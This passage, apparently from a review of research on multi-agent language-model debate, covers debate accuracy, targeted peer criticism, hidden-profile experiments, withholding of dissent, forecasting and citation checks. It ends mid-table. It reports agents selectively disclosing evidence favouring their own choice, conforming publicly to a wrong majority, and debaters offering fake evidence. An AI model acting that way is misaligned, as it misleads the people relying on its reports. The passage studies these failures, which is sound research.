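Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, even though each answer after debate took three attempts instead of one. Many of the differences are too small to distinguish from chance, since each score comes from five samples of 100 questions. But on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, all ten groups did worse after debate.

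One of its questions is what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating". An agent can argue plausibly for any of these without showing that the others are wrong. On grade-school mathematics, where an agent can check each step, debate helped six groups and hurt four.

The groups that gained most from debate would often have scored higher by asking only their best member. With one agent of each model, debate raised the MMLU score by 5.6 points, to 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. Two weaker agents can outvote the strongest one, and in a debate they can also lead it to change its answer. Agents were most likely to change a correct answer when no peer agreed with it. However, this experiment had no reflection control, so some of the changes from right to wrong might have happened without messages.

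Bertalanič and Fortuna did include that control, along with a test in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. On hard arithmetic with Qwen2.5-7B, debate did worse than both. The table shows the other five comparisons, each with groups of ten agents and 100 questions.

| | Debate | Revising alone | Reading unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
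| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

The MMLU questions came from difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic. Revising alone beat debate every time, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Unrelated reasoning beat relevant reasoning in all comparisons but the last. The unrelated reasoning may have helped by showing agents a useful way to lay out a calculation, and it couldn't push them toward a particular wrong answer.

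Qwen and Ministral agents failed in different ways. Qwen agents agreed too readily. On arithmetic, an average of 83.5% of them gave the group's most common answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after revising alone, but the group was less accurate after debate. Ministral agents instead abandoned 70% of their right answers on arithmetic, and agreement within the group fell. At least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 53% of the problems, but the group's vote was right on only 20.7%. Ministral agents also wrote longer responses in debate, so some of the loss may come from responses cut off at the 350-token limit for these problems.

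Cutting every rationale to 140 tokens may have removed the step a reader needed, so this is a harsh test of shared reasoning. When each Qwen agent saw two peers instead of nine, debate still never beat revising alone. Debate lost even though it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Most of the extra tokens came from agents reading each other's messages.

### Criticising one peer's reasoning

In an ordinary debate, every agent receives the same solutions, but none has to look for mistakes in them. In *Beyond Answer Sharing*, Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) added a step called TrueMAD. Before each revision, every agent writes a separate message to each of its peers about that peer's solution. The message can support the solution, point out an error, suggest an improvement or ask a question. Each agent then revises after reading the shared solutions and the messages addressed to it.

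In Du and colleagues' gem problem, one agent counted the rubies correctly but got the emeralds wrong and answered 560. In an ordinary debate, it would see a complete solution ending in 595 and have to work out for itself where the two solutions differ. Another agent could instead tell it that its 140 rubies are right but that the emeralds should be twice 140, or 280, which it can check in one step.

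Four agents send a total of 12 such messages before each revision. Over four revisions, this adds 48 responses to the 20 in ordinary debate, so any improvement might come from the extra computation. Bao and colleagues therefore ran two controls with the same number of extra responses. In one, agents wrote general notes about the group's solutions, and a program distributed these notes at random. In the other, each agent criticised its own solution. The table shows the average accuracy of individual agents, all copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, after the last round.

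| | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 29.8% | 54.1% | 77.9% |
| With general notes | 31.5% | 56.4% | 77.1% |
| With self-criticism | 33.3% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| With targeted messages | 35.4% | 58.0% | 79.3% |

Targeted messages did best on all three tests, by an average of 2.6 points over general notes and 3.2 points over self-criticism. Telling agents to evaluate each other's answers critically helped much less, adding at most about 1 point over ordinary debate. But the lead of targeted messages over the better control is modest. On AIME it is 2 points, or about two of the 90 problems. Each method had its own set of first answers, so one may have started with better answers by chance. Bao and colleagues also didn't compare targeted messages with a vote among 68 independent answers, which would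 require about the same number of responses.

The changes agents made to their answers are better evidence that the messages helped them tell right from wrong. On AIME, an agent in an ordinary debate was 0.85 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. With targeted messages, it was 1.96 times as likely. By the break-even formula for recovery and vulnerability, debate raises accuracy only while accuracy is below 46% at the first ratio and below 66% at the second. The ratio also rose on the other two tests.

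Targeted messages also helped right answers spread from a minority. On AIME, when only one of the four agents was right, at least two were right a round later in 25% of cases with ordinary debate and 55% with targeted messages. The increases were smaller on GPQA-Diamond (25% to 32%) and TruthfulQA (14% to 25%).

Most of the benefit came on questions where at most one agent started with the right answer. Individual accuracy on these questions rose from 8% to 15% on AIME, 10% to 17% on GPQA-Diamond and 7% to 16% on TruthfulQA. Where at least three agents started out right, accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points, so sharing reasoning corrected more errors without leading many more agents to abandon right answers. Even so, most groups that started with a wrong majority stayed wrong.

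### Training agents to judge rival solutions

Developers usually train models to solve problems alone, so a model in a debate has had little practice deciding which of two conflicting solutions is right. *Learning from Self-Debate* describes a way to give it that practice.

1. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem.
2. A program picks two of them, for instance one that gives the most common answer and one that gives the second most common.
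3. The model reads both, in random order, and writes a new solution.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for right answers, both in its first solutions and in those it writes after reading the pair.

Randomizing the order of the two solutions matters because the most common answer is more often right. If it always came first, the model could earn the reward by choosing the first solution without reading either.

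The theory behind this method adds the agent's own criticism to Choi and colleagues' model, in which exchanging answers brings no expected gain among equally reliable agents. Suppose the agent is right with probability *p*, its counts add up to *s*, and it reads *n* equally reliable peers. It then adds *m* further counts according to its own assessment of the solutions, and a share *c* of these goes to the right answer on average. Its expected chance of being right becomes

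$$p + \frac{m(c-p)}{s+n+m}$$

The agent improves only if its assessment favours the right answer more strongly than its existing belief does (*c* > *p*). The agent in the earlier example has a count of 2 for the right answer, 1 for the wrong one and three peers. Suppose its assessment adds one count. If the assessment is right 90% of the time, the agent's chance of being right rises from 66.7% to 70.0%. If it is right only 50% of the time, the chance falls to 64.3%, so an agent that assesses arguments poorly would do better to ignore them and just count the answers.

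Each further round of exchange helps less than the one before. With the 90% assessment, further rounds take the agent to 71.8% and then 73.0%, because each new count is added to a larger total and so changes it less. Meanwhile, the agents read increasingly similar solutions and their errors become more correlated, which weakens the final vote. In the experiments, accuracy on three of the four mathematics tests rose in the early rounds and then declined.

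The experiments compared this training with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. Five copies of a model answered, then debated for one round. The table shows average accuracy on the four tests.

| Model | Ordinary training: vote → debate | Trained on rival solutions: vote → debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% → 33.6% | 34.1% → 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% → 52.9% | 54.2% → 57.7% |
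| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% → 53.6% | 56.7% → 61.6% |

Debate scored almost no higher than a vote on the models' first answers after ordinary training, but 1.7 to 4.9 points higher after training on rival solutions. Training on rival solutions also improved the first answers, though the added solutions gave the models up to twice as much practice on each problem.

The comparison in this table favours debate, because the debate uses ten responses and the vote uses five. Results for other group sizes allow a rough comparison with more similar numbers of responses. With the smallest model, three trained agents that debated once (six responses) scored 35.1%, while a vote among seven first answers scored 35.3%. With the 4B model, a debate with six responses scored 54.4% and a vote among five scored 54.2%. In these small groups, most or all of debate's advantage disappears when the vote uses a similar number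 of responses.

No vote with ten answers is available for the 8B model. A vote among 32 answers beat the five-agent debate on all three harder tests, for example by 43.4% to 37.9% on the 2024 AIME problems, but it used about three times as many responses. The training clearly makes agents better at using each other's solutions, but it remains unclear whether debate after training is a better use of computation than collecting more independent answers.

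### Would stronger models do better?

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. Batra and colleagues tested models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, and Bertalanič and Fortuna used models with 7 or 8 billion. The strongest model in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* was GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024. The training experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

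Stronger models should be better at finding errors in a calculation, which would make their peers' working more useful to them, but they may also write more convincing arguments for their own mistakes. The available comparisons are somewhat encouraging. After training on rival solutions, larger models gained more from debate. Targeted messages also helped larger or stronger models on AIME, raising Qwen3-32B from 24.0% to 27.7% and GPT-4.1-mini from 62.9% to 67.3%. But Bao and colleagues ran the controls for extra computation only on Qwen3-30B-A3B, so we don't know how much of the gains for Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini came from the targeting.

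It is also unknown whether stronger models respond as much to the label on a message, or decide as early, as the small ones did. Batra and colleagues measured these effects using the models' token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their best models. A researcher could still give such a model the four versions of a message and count how often it changes its answer. Recording corrections and corruptions separately would show whether the model responds differently to right and wrong arguments.

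## Why does evidence held by one member go unused?

In most of the debates described so far, all the agents were given the same question, so their messages could offer new arguments but rarely new facts. Many real teams divide the evidence among their members. When a computer system fails, for example, one agent may read the network logs while another reads the hardware sensors. Psychologists study such teams with a task called a hidden profile, in which members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

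*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes a small example in which three members choose between two options using 11 equally convincing facts. The options are called A and B here, with the paper's labels swapped.

| | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
| Known to all three members | 4 | 1 |
| Known only to the first member | 0 | 2 |
| Known only to the second member | 0 | 2 |
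| Known only to the third member | 0 | 2 |
| What each member knows | 4 | 3 |
| All the facts together | 4 | 7 |

Each member prefers A, although the facts as a whole favour B. If the members share only their answers, they find that they agree and have no reason to look further.

Sharing confidences makes the problem worse. Suppose each fact doubles the odds of the option it supports. Each member then has odds of 2 to 1 for A, or 67% confidence. A listener who treats the three confidences as independent multiplies the odds and gets 8 to 1, or 89%, for A. The correct figure is 89% for B, but the listener has counted the shared facts, most of which favour A, three times.

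A member who hears any two of the four facts that only the others hold will count five facts for B and four for A. But Stasser and Titus argue that discussions tend to leave such facts out, because people mention only some of what they know, and a fact that three people know has three chances to come up instead of one. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a shared fact comes up 66% of the time and an unshared one 30%. On average, the group then hears 2.6 facts for A and 2.5 for B, so B loses its lead.

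People also tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer. If each member has a 40% chance of mentioning each fact they know for A, and a 20% chance for each fact they know for B, the group hears on average 3.1 facts for A and 1.7 for B. The discussion now supports the wrong option, although nobody has said anything false.

### Hidden profiles in human groups

Stasser and Titus tested this account by having groups of four students choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight attractive traits, and the other two had four each. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In the others, each member read only two of the best candidate's attractive traits but all of his unattractive ones.

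| | Everyone read all the facts | Facts divided among members |
|---|---|---|
| Members who preferred the best candidate before discussion | 67% | 23% |
| Members who preferred him after discussion | 85% | 19% |
| Groups that chose him | 83% | 18% |

Together, the students had all the facts, and they knew that the others might have different information, but discussion didn't bring them closer to the best choice. A memory test suggests why. After the discussion, students whose facts had been divided remembered more good points about the winner, most of which the whole group had read beforehand. They didn't remember significantly more of the winner's bad points, most of which only one member had.

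Only seven of the 38 groups with divided facts chose the best candidate, and all seven had at least two members who preferred him from the start. Groups did no better when the other members were split between the two weaker candidates, although that split might have led to a more thorough debate.

Students may miss the best candidate because they disagree about what makes a good president. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes ruled out such disagreement in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* by giving every trait a numerical rating and paying people for choosing the best option. Their groups still chose it less often than they would have by guessing.

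Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. They found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among members than when everyone had them all, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups talked for longer, but a greater share of their discussion was about facts everyone already had.

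Discussing shared facts, the ones every member already knows, may do little harm. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They mostly discussed shared facts, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how many unshared facts they discussed. *Process gains in group decision making* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2011) similarly attributes poor decisions more to groups pooling too little information overall than to a bias towards shared facts. Some groups in that research failed even when nothing had gone wrong in the discussion, so people can hear the decisive facts and still not use them.

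People stay silent partly for social reasons. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, group members rate each other as more capable when they mention facts that everyone knows. Experts and leaders, who have less need to impress, bring up more unshared facts. This motive presumably matters less to language agents, but they could still leave evidence unused because shared facts have more chances to come up and the members' first preferences all favor the wrong option.

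### Stating preferences before facts

Group members can pay less attention to each other's facts once they know each other's preferences. *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) reports three experiments in which some participants received made-up information about the other members' preferences before they saw the others' facts. These participants solved the hidden profile less often than participants who weren't told any preferences, because they paid less attention to the facts. In a further experiment with real discussions, groups that began by sharing preferences also did worse. Mojzisch told the British Psychological Society that 90% of group discussions begin this way.

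Multi-agent debate usually begins this way too. The agents answer separately, which protects them from the first speaker's mistake, but the first information they then share includes their answers. In a hidden profile, the agents may all give the same wrong answer.

Juries differ in the same way. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Hastie, Penrod and Pennington distinguished verdict-driven from evidence-driven mock juries. Verdict-driven juries vote early, and jurors then mostly argue for the verdict they backed. Evidence-driven juries go through the testimony together to work out what happened before they vote. They took longer and examined the evidence more thoroughly. But the juries settled into these styles on their own, so some of the difference may come from who was on them or how divided they were at the start.

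A group that votes before sharing its evidence can reach a verdict that the combined evidence doesn't support. In an example from Meyen and colleagues, three jurors all know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different exonerating fact. All three would vote guilty, and weighting their votes by confidence would give the same verdict. If they shared their evidence first, they would find three facts in the suspect's favour and two against.

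### How language agents do on HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built a set of 65 hidden profiles for language agents, called HiddenBench, which they describe in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one of them, four agents decide whether people should take shelter in North Hill, East Town or West City. All the agents know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one further fact:

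- The river is just below the level of the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. As with the two coins, each fact is of little use until an agent combines it with another.

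Across 15 models from 2025 and earlier, groups got 30.1% of the tasks right after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts got 80.7% right. The best groups, made up of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for one fully informed copy. Models that did well alone didn't reliably do well in groups.

The way the tasks were chosen somewhat favored the fully informed agent. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65, and the researchers kept only those that it usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved without them. This makes the tasks good tests of pooling, but real problems with divided evidence may also be hard for someone who has all of it.

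People also did three of the tasks. Human groups scored 12.5% before discussion and 38.5% after it, while people given all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 agents scored 0.8% before discussion and 23.3% after it, while a fully informed agent scored 73.3%. Discussion closed about half of the gap between the initial and fully informed scores for people, and about a third for the agents.

To find out whether agents failed to share their facts or failed to use them, the researchers changed the discussion on 18 tasks.

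| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Another agent summarises what has come up in each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents share one or two important facts and a doubt about the leading answer, then weigh the evidence and vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| A program adds everything an agent knows to its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them, so most of the failure came from not sharing them. Sharing everything was easy here because each agent held so little information, but it would be impractical if each had read a hundred files. The two-stage procedure in the third row is more realistic because it recovered most of the loss without telling agents that their information differed.

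Simply asking agents to share what they knew worked less well. On the three tasks with human results, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 36.7% with a prompt mentioning that others might have different information, and to 46.7% with an instruction to share everything. Longer discussions didn't reliably help. Accuracy was 23.3% after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20.

Telling one agent in a group of four to argue against the others raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% for GPT-4.1, but lowered it from 88.9% to 30.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An instruction to disagree gives an agent no new facts to share, and it can disrupt a group that was already pooling its facts.

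Newer models still leave facts out of group discussions. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report that groups of DeepSeek-v4-Pro agents solved 43.1% of the tasks when they took turns speaking, compared with 95.4% for one agent with all the facts. They then added a controller that chooses the next step in the discussion. It can ask an agent to challenge the leading answer or explain a disagreement, or ask the agent that has contributed least for a fact nobody has mentioned. When the controller chose steps by simple rules, accuracy averaged 83% across 12 models, up from 26% with turn-taking.

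Leaving out requests for the least-heard agent's facts caused the largest average drop in accuracy. But the controller needs much more computation, because it tries out the alternatives at each step before choosing one. The comparison with turn-taking may also be uneven. The controllers' scores are all multiples of 1/45 and the turn-taking scores are not, so the two were probably tested on different numbers of cases.

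### When a correct minority can grow

Even if no agent has the decisive facts at first, one may work out the right answer after hearing a few of them. It then has to decide whether to contradict the others. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models what happens next in a large group where nearly everyone is wrong.

In the model, each agent has a private belief, makes a public statement, and sees the statements of at least three others. An agent that disagrees with most of those statements does one of two things.

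- With probability *c*, the withholding rate, it states the majority's answer. It then also adopts that answer as its own belief with probability *a*, the internalisation rate.
- Otherwise it states its own belief, and may reconsider it in response to the disagreement it sees.

Agents that agree with the majority can also reconsider when they see another agent dissent. An agent is more likely to reconsider when more of the statements it sees contradict it. The net correction rate, γ, is the rate at which agents facing dissent move from wrong to right, minus the rate at which they move from right to wrong.

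Suppose 100 agents in a very large group are right, and *a* is 0.5. The table shows what happens to these agents, ignoring the one-round delay before a statement affects others.

| | 40% withhold their dissent | 70% withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Right agents that stay silent and adopt the wrong answer | −20 | −35 |
| Right agents that speak up but change their minds | −12 | −6 |
| Wrong agents won over by those that speak up | +48 | +24 |
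| Right agents afterwards | 116 | 83 |

Each right agent that speaks up adds γ right agents on average, and each that stays silent removes *a*. The minority therefore grows only if (1 − *c*)γ is greater than *ca*, which means

$$c < \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}$$

With *a* = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If γ were 0.1, the threshold would fall to about 0.17, because speaking up would rarely persuade anyone. If *a* were 0, the threshold would be 1, because agents that kept their beliefs while staying silent could always speak up later.

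The threshold applies to groups that start out almost entirely wrong. When withholding exceeds it, a group can still reach the right answer if enough of its members start out right.

### Do agents hide their doubts or their evidence?

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model with nine language models in groups of five. The agents acted as a hiring panel choosing between two candidates, and the better candidate had more positive findings. In each of three rounds, every agent published a recommendation and could disclose one of its private findings. The researchers separately asked each agent for its private answer.

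The result of this task depends heavily on which findings the agents disclose. In the hardest version, all five agents read the same four findings, three for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Each agent also has three private findings, two for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so each sees four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger.

| What each agent discloses in the first round | Each agent's count for the stronger candidate | For the weaker candidate |
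|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 4 |
| A finding for the stronger candidate | 7 | 4 |
| The finding for the weaker candidate, which it prefers | 3 | 8 |
| All its findings, if the rules allowed it | 11 | 8 |

Reasoning models tended to share findings that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right one. GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, more often shared enough evidence to settle the question. It used that evidence less well, but still gained more from discussion than the reasoning models did.

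The further a model's withholding rate was above the threshold, the less discussion helped. Telling agents to value the team's cohesion raised the withholding rate, and telling them that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement" lowered it. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses, but was unclear on questions that required combining several documents.

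The measured withholding rate includes every case in which an agent privately opposed the majority in one round and publicly agreed with it in the next. Some of these agents had really changed their minds rather than hiding their disagreement. To separate the two, Mansuri and colleagues replaced agents' public answers with their private ones in four of the models. This increased the benefit of discussion only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models' public and private answers already matched. When they instead forced every agent to state the majority's answer, the benefit nearly disappeared.

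In most of the cases counted as withholding among reasoning models, the disclosed evidence supported the majority, so these agents may have been responding sensibly to a one-sided selection of facts. They needed to disclose the facts that counted against their conclusions as well as the conclusions themselves. Asking them to be honest about their conclusions wouldn't fix the problem, because they had already stated what they believed.

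Switching reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting in one case, increased the benefit of discussion in all six models tested. Withholding didn't change consistently, but agents held on to minority answers more often in private and corrected more errors. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that reasoning helps agents resist wrong peers on mathematics questions. The difference may be that a mathematics question contains everything an agent needs to work out the answer. On the hiring panel, an agent that carefully counts an incomplete set of findings will choose the wrong candidate.

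The threshold formula also leaves out the main way to solve a hidden profile, which is to share private findings. In the model, dissent makes agents reconsider but gives them no facts. When Mansuri and colleagues simulated discussions using the measured rates, the model predicted fewer recoveries from a wrong majority than occurred in the real discussions, where groups recovered when private findings reached them. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing how open groups are to dissent than for predicting how often they will answer correctly.

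### Forecasting with the same evidence or different evidence

HiddenBench and the hiring panel are built so that pooling the facts gives the right answer. Forecasts of real events are a less artificial test, because nobody has arranged the evidence to mislead. Two studies varied whether agents had the same information, and their results seem to conflict on whether it matters.

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) gave groups of three agents 202 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament. The agents made separate forecasts, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and revised once. Each group contained either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro or three copies of one of these models. Each agent received either all the prepared background information or a different third of it.

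The table shows the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to what happened, so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.693.

| Group | Information | Before exchange | After exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 |
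| Copies of one model | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 |

Exchanging forecasts helped groups of different models by about the same amount whether or not the models had the same information. The improvement was statistically significant only when they had the same information, because results varied more when the information was divided. Groups of copies of one model didn't benefit in either case.

However, the agents' first forecasts showed no significant difference in accuracy between having all of the information and having none. Gemini 2.5 Pro had condensed forecasters' comments into three short summaries, which may have removed whatever was useful. If a fact doesn't help an agent that has it, passing it on can't help the others, so this experiment can't show what happens when agents pool useful evidence.

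Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, collected up to 30 documents for each of 375 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Three agents, each a copy of GPT-5.4-mini, all received the half that a search program rated most relevant, and the program divided the rest among them. With 30 documents, each agent read 15 that everyone had and 5 that only it had. The agents then exchanged forecasts and rationales once.

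The Brier score in the table is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Set-up | Brier score | Right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: divided documents, one exchange with rationales | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| No exchange | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Exchange without rationales | 0.211 | 70.4% |
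| All agents read all the documents | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| A second exchange | 0.196 | 75.7% |

Dividing the documents among the agents improved the score from 0.193 to 0.178 (lower is better). The paper concludes that most of the benefit of deliberation disappears without this division, but from its figures, the loss seems closer to half. Deliberation improved the score by 0.028 when the documents were divided, and giving every agent all the documents lost 0.015 of that improvement. The difference in accuracy is about eight questions out of 375. Some of the gain from dividing the documents may also have come from giving each agent less to read, since long prompts can distract a model.

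Agents that exchanged only their forecasts did no better than agents that exchanged nothing, but exchanging rationales produced a clear gain. Chun and Ahmed's experiments showed that removing agents' reasoning often does little harm when they have all read the same question and nothing else. In the forecasting task, however, each agent had private documents and could pass on what they contained only through its rationale.

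Agents that exchange only numbers can still gain information about the outcome. A forecast based on a private document can reveal something about the document, and ideal reasoners can sometimes recover every relevant fact from each other's probabilities. The agents in the experiment didn't manage this. Li, Tao and colleagues explain the failure with a theorem from information theory, but they go too far in taking it to mean that such a gain is impossible.

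The two studies are therefore compatible. Agents in the later study had useful documents to share, while the summaries in the earlier study made no measurable difference even to the agents that read them. This probably also explains why copies of one model benefited in the later study. Copies have little new information to give each other unless they have read different documents.

How the studies combined the final forecasts may also have mattered. Schneider and Schramm took the median, so a single well-informed agent's forecast can have little effect on the result. If two agents say 40% and a third with decisive evidence says 95%, the median is 40%. The later study gave extreme forecasts more weight, and its formula would turn the same three numbers into about 90%. This worked well on the Polymarket questions, where the most extreme quarter of forecasts were on the right side 94.7% of the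 time and the least extreme quarter only 62.7%. With equal weights, the Brier score worsened from 0.178 to 0.196. But the formula would give just as much weight to an equally extreme forecast from an agent whose one private document was wrong.

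## Do citations help agents reject false claims?

When agents hold different facts, each has to rely on the others for facts it hasn't seen, and some of what they report may be wrong. A citation should let the receiver check these reports. How much it can check depends on whether the sender's evidence is a claim that a source exists, a quotation that matches a text, or a result that the receiver can reproduce.

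*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated. One of them was the false claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. The fact-checkers' evidence put the share at 8.2%, 10% and 10.9%. The messages in the table are invented.

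| Kind of evidence | Message in defence of the false claim | Where the error would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that a source exists | "Official statistics confirm the 24%." | Only if the receiver looks for the statistics itself |
| A matched quotation | "The ministry's report says 'tourism accounts for 24%'." | A program rejects the quotation if the report doesn't contain those words. If the report says "24% of export earnings", the words match and a reader has to notice the difference. |
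| A reproducible result | "I divided tourism revenue by GDP. Here are both figures and where I downloaded them." | Repeating the division exposes a miscalculation, and repeating the download exposes invented figures. An error in the database itself would survive both. |

Checking that a quotation appears word for word in its source rules out invented quotations, but it helps the receiver only to the extent that false claims fail the check more often than true ones. Suppose the receiver thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and another agent can find a real quotation that seems to support it 90% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Finding such a quotation multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the receiver's confidence from 50% to 60%. Reading the quotation in context helps more in this example. If only 10% of false claims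 pass both checks, while 90% of true ones still do, the odds rise ninefold and the receiver can be 90% confident.

### Verified quotations before a judge

In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, two models read a text and argued for opposing answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't see the text, but a program checked the debaters' quotations against it. The debaters tended to be more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. We can't tell how much of this advantage came from checking the quotations, because they also showed the judge passages it would not otherwise have seen.

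*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of check with a judge that could read everything. Two models debated whether a response written by GPT-4 contained an error. The researchers told them to work together, supply points the other had missed and mark their quotations from the task. A program labelled each quotation as verified if it matched the task word for word, and the researchers warned the judge not to trust unverified quotations.

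The researchers then removed only the quotation system from the debate. The table shows F2 scores out of 100 for Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini. F2 combines the share of faulty responses that the system flags with the share of flagged responses that are faulty, and gives more weight to the first.

| What GPT-4 had been asked to do | With verified quotations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Write a mathematics problem that meets given requirements | 89.88 | 89.69 |
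| Check a claim against supplied evidence | 88.98 | 88.30 |
| Decide whether a factual question can be answered | 79.74 | 80.47 |
| Average | 86.20 | 86.15 |

The paper concludes that every component of its method contributes, but a difference of 0.05 points is no evidence for this one. When the same pair repeated the debates ten times with some randomness, its average score had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The small differences are at least in a plausible direction, since quotations did best where the task supplied evidence to quote and slightly worse than nothing where the answer depended mostly on general knowledge.

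This test measures the effect of citation fairly directly because it holds the evidence constant, but citations had little chance to help. The judge already had the text. The models debated only when their first answers differed, so quotations could affect only some of the verdicts. Quotations might still matter to a receiver that lacks the source or has too much material to read.

The debaters' goal made a larger difference. When the same two models competed to defend opposite verdicts, they scored 80.2 with Llama as the judge and 56.4 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-4o-mini working alone scored 82.2. The competing debaters made overconfident claims and offered what Chen and colleagues call fake evidence, often by misinterpreting the task's requirements. Checking quotes against the source text can't catch this, because a debater can quote a requirement exactly and then misstate what it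 means. The competing debaters did worse than the cooperating ones partly because they argued about every response, including those on which the models had first agreed. But they still did worse when the researchers limited them to disagreements.

### What retrieval adds

Agents that can search for documents have more sources to cite. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks in areas such as medicine, finance and programming, using groups that mostly had three to seven agents. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts, giving the agents retrieved evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and neither did assigning explicit roles.

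This is a very large improvement, but it doesn't show how much citing helped. Retrieval gave the agents a way to check each other, but it also gave them facts they would otherwise have had to remember. An agent that finds the answer in a document may get it right without reading any peer's message. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need to give some groups the same documents but no way to refer to them in their messages.

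Agents can also fail to use evidence they have. Pitre and colleagues had language models label what went wrong in 3,211 failed debates, and a sample of the labels matched human judgements fairly well. One label, premature consensus, covers groups that agree before properly checking the answer. The last column below is calculated from the ratios they report.

| Earlier problem | Later problem | How often it followed | How often it occurred in comparable debates without the earlier problem |
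|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | Agents ignore a tool result | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Premature consensus | Agents ignore a correction | 16.5% | 10.2% |
| Agents ignore a tool result | Premature consensus | 70.7% | 51.6% |
| Agents ignore a correction | Premature consensus | 60.4% | 49.5% |

Agents that have already agreed may see no reason to look at another document. But agents that ignore evidence also tend to agree early, and difficult questions could cause both problems, so the researchers don't claim that agreeing early makes agents ignore evidence.

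They also labelled 500 debates that ended with the right answer. Mistakes in using tools or evidence were about as common in these (39%) as in failed debates (38%), but premature consensus was much less common (20% versus 71%). This suggests that groups often recover from misusing a source if they keep examining their answer. However, the instructions for labelling failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong, while those for successful debates hid the outcome, so part of the difference in premature consensus may come from the labelling.

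### Debating claims with the same evidence

To test whether debate helps agents use evidence, experimenters must compare the debaters with a single agent that has the same documents. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on 500 AVeriTeC claims. One agent argued that the claim was true and another that it was false, both using the same evidence, and a moderator chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

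| Method | Fact-checkers' evidence | Evidence found by a search program | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
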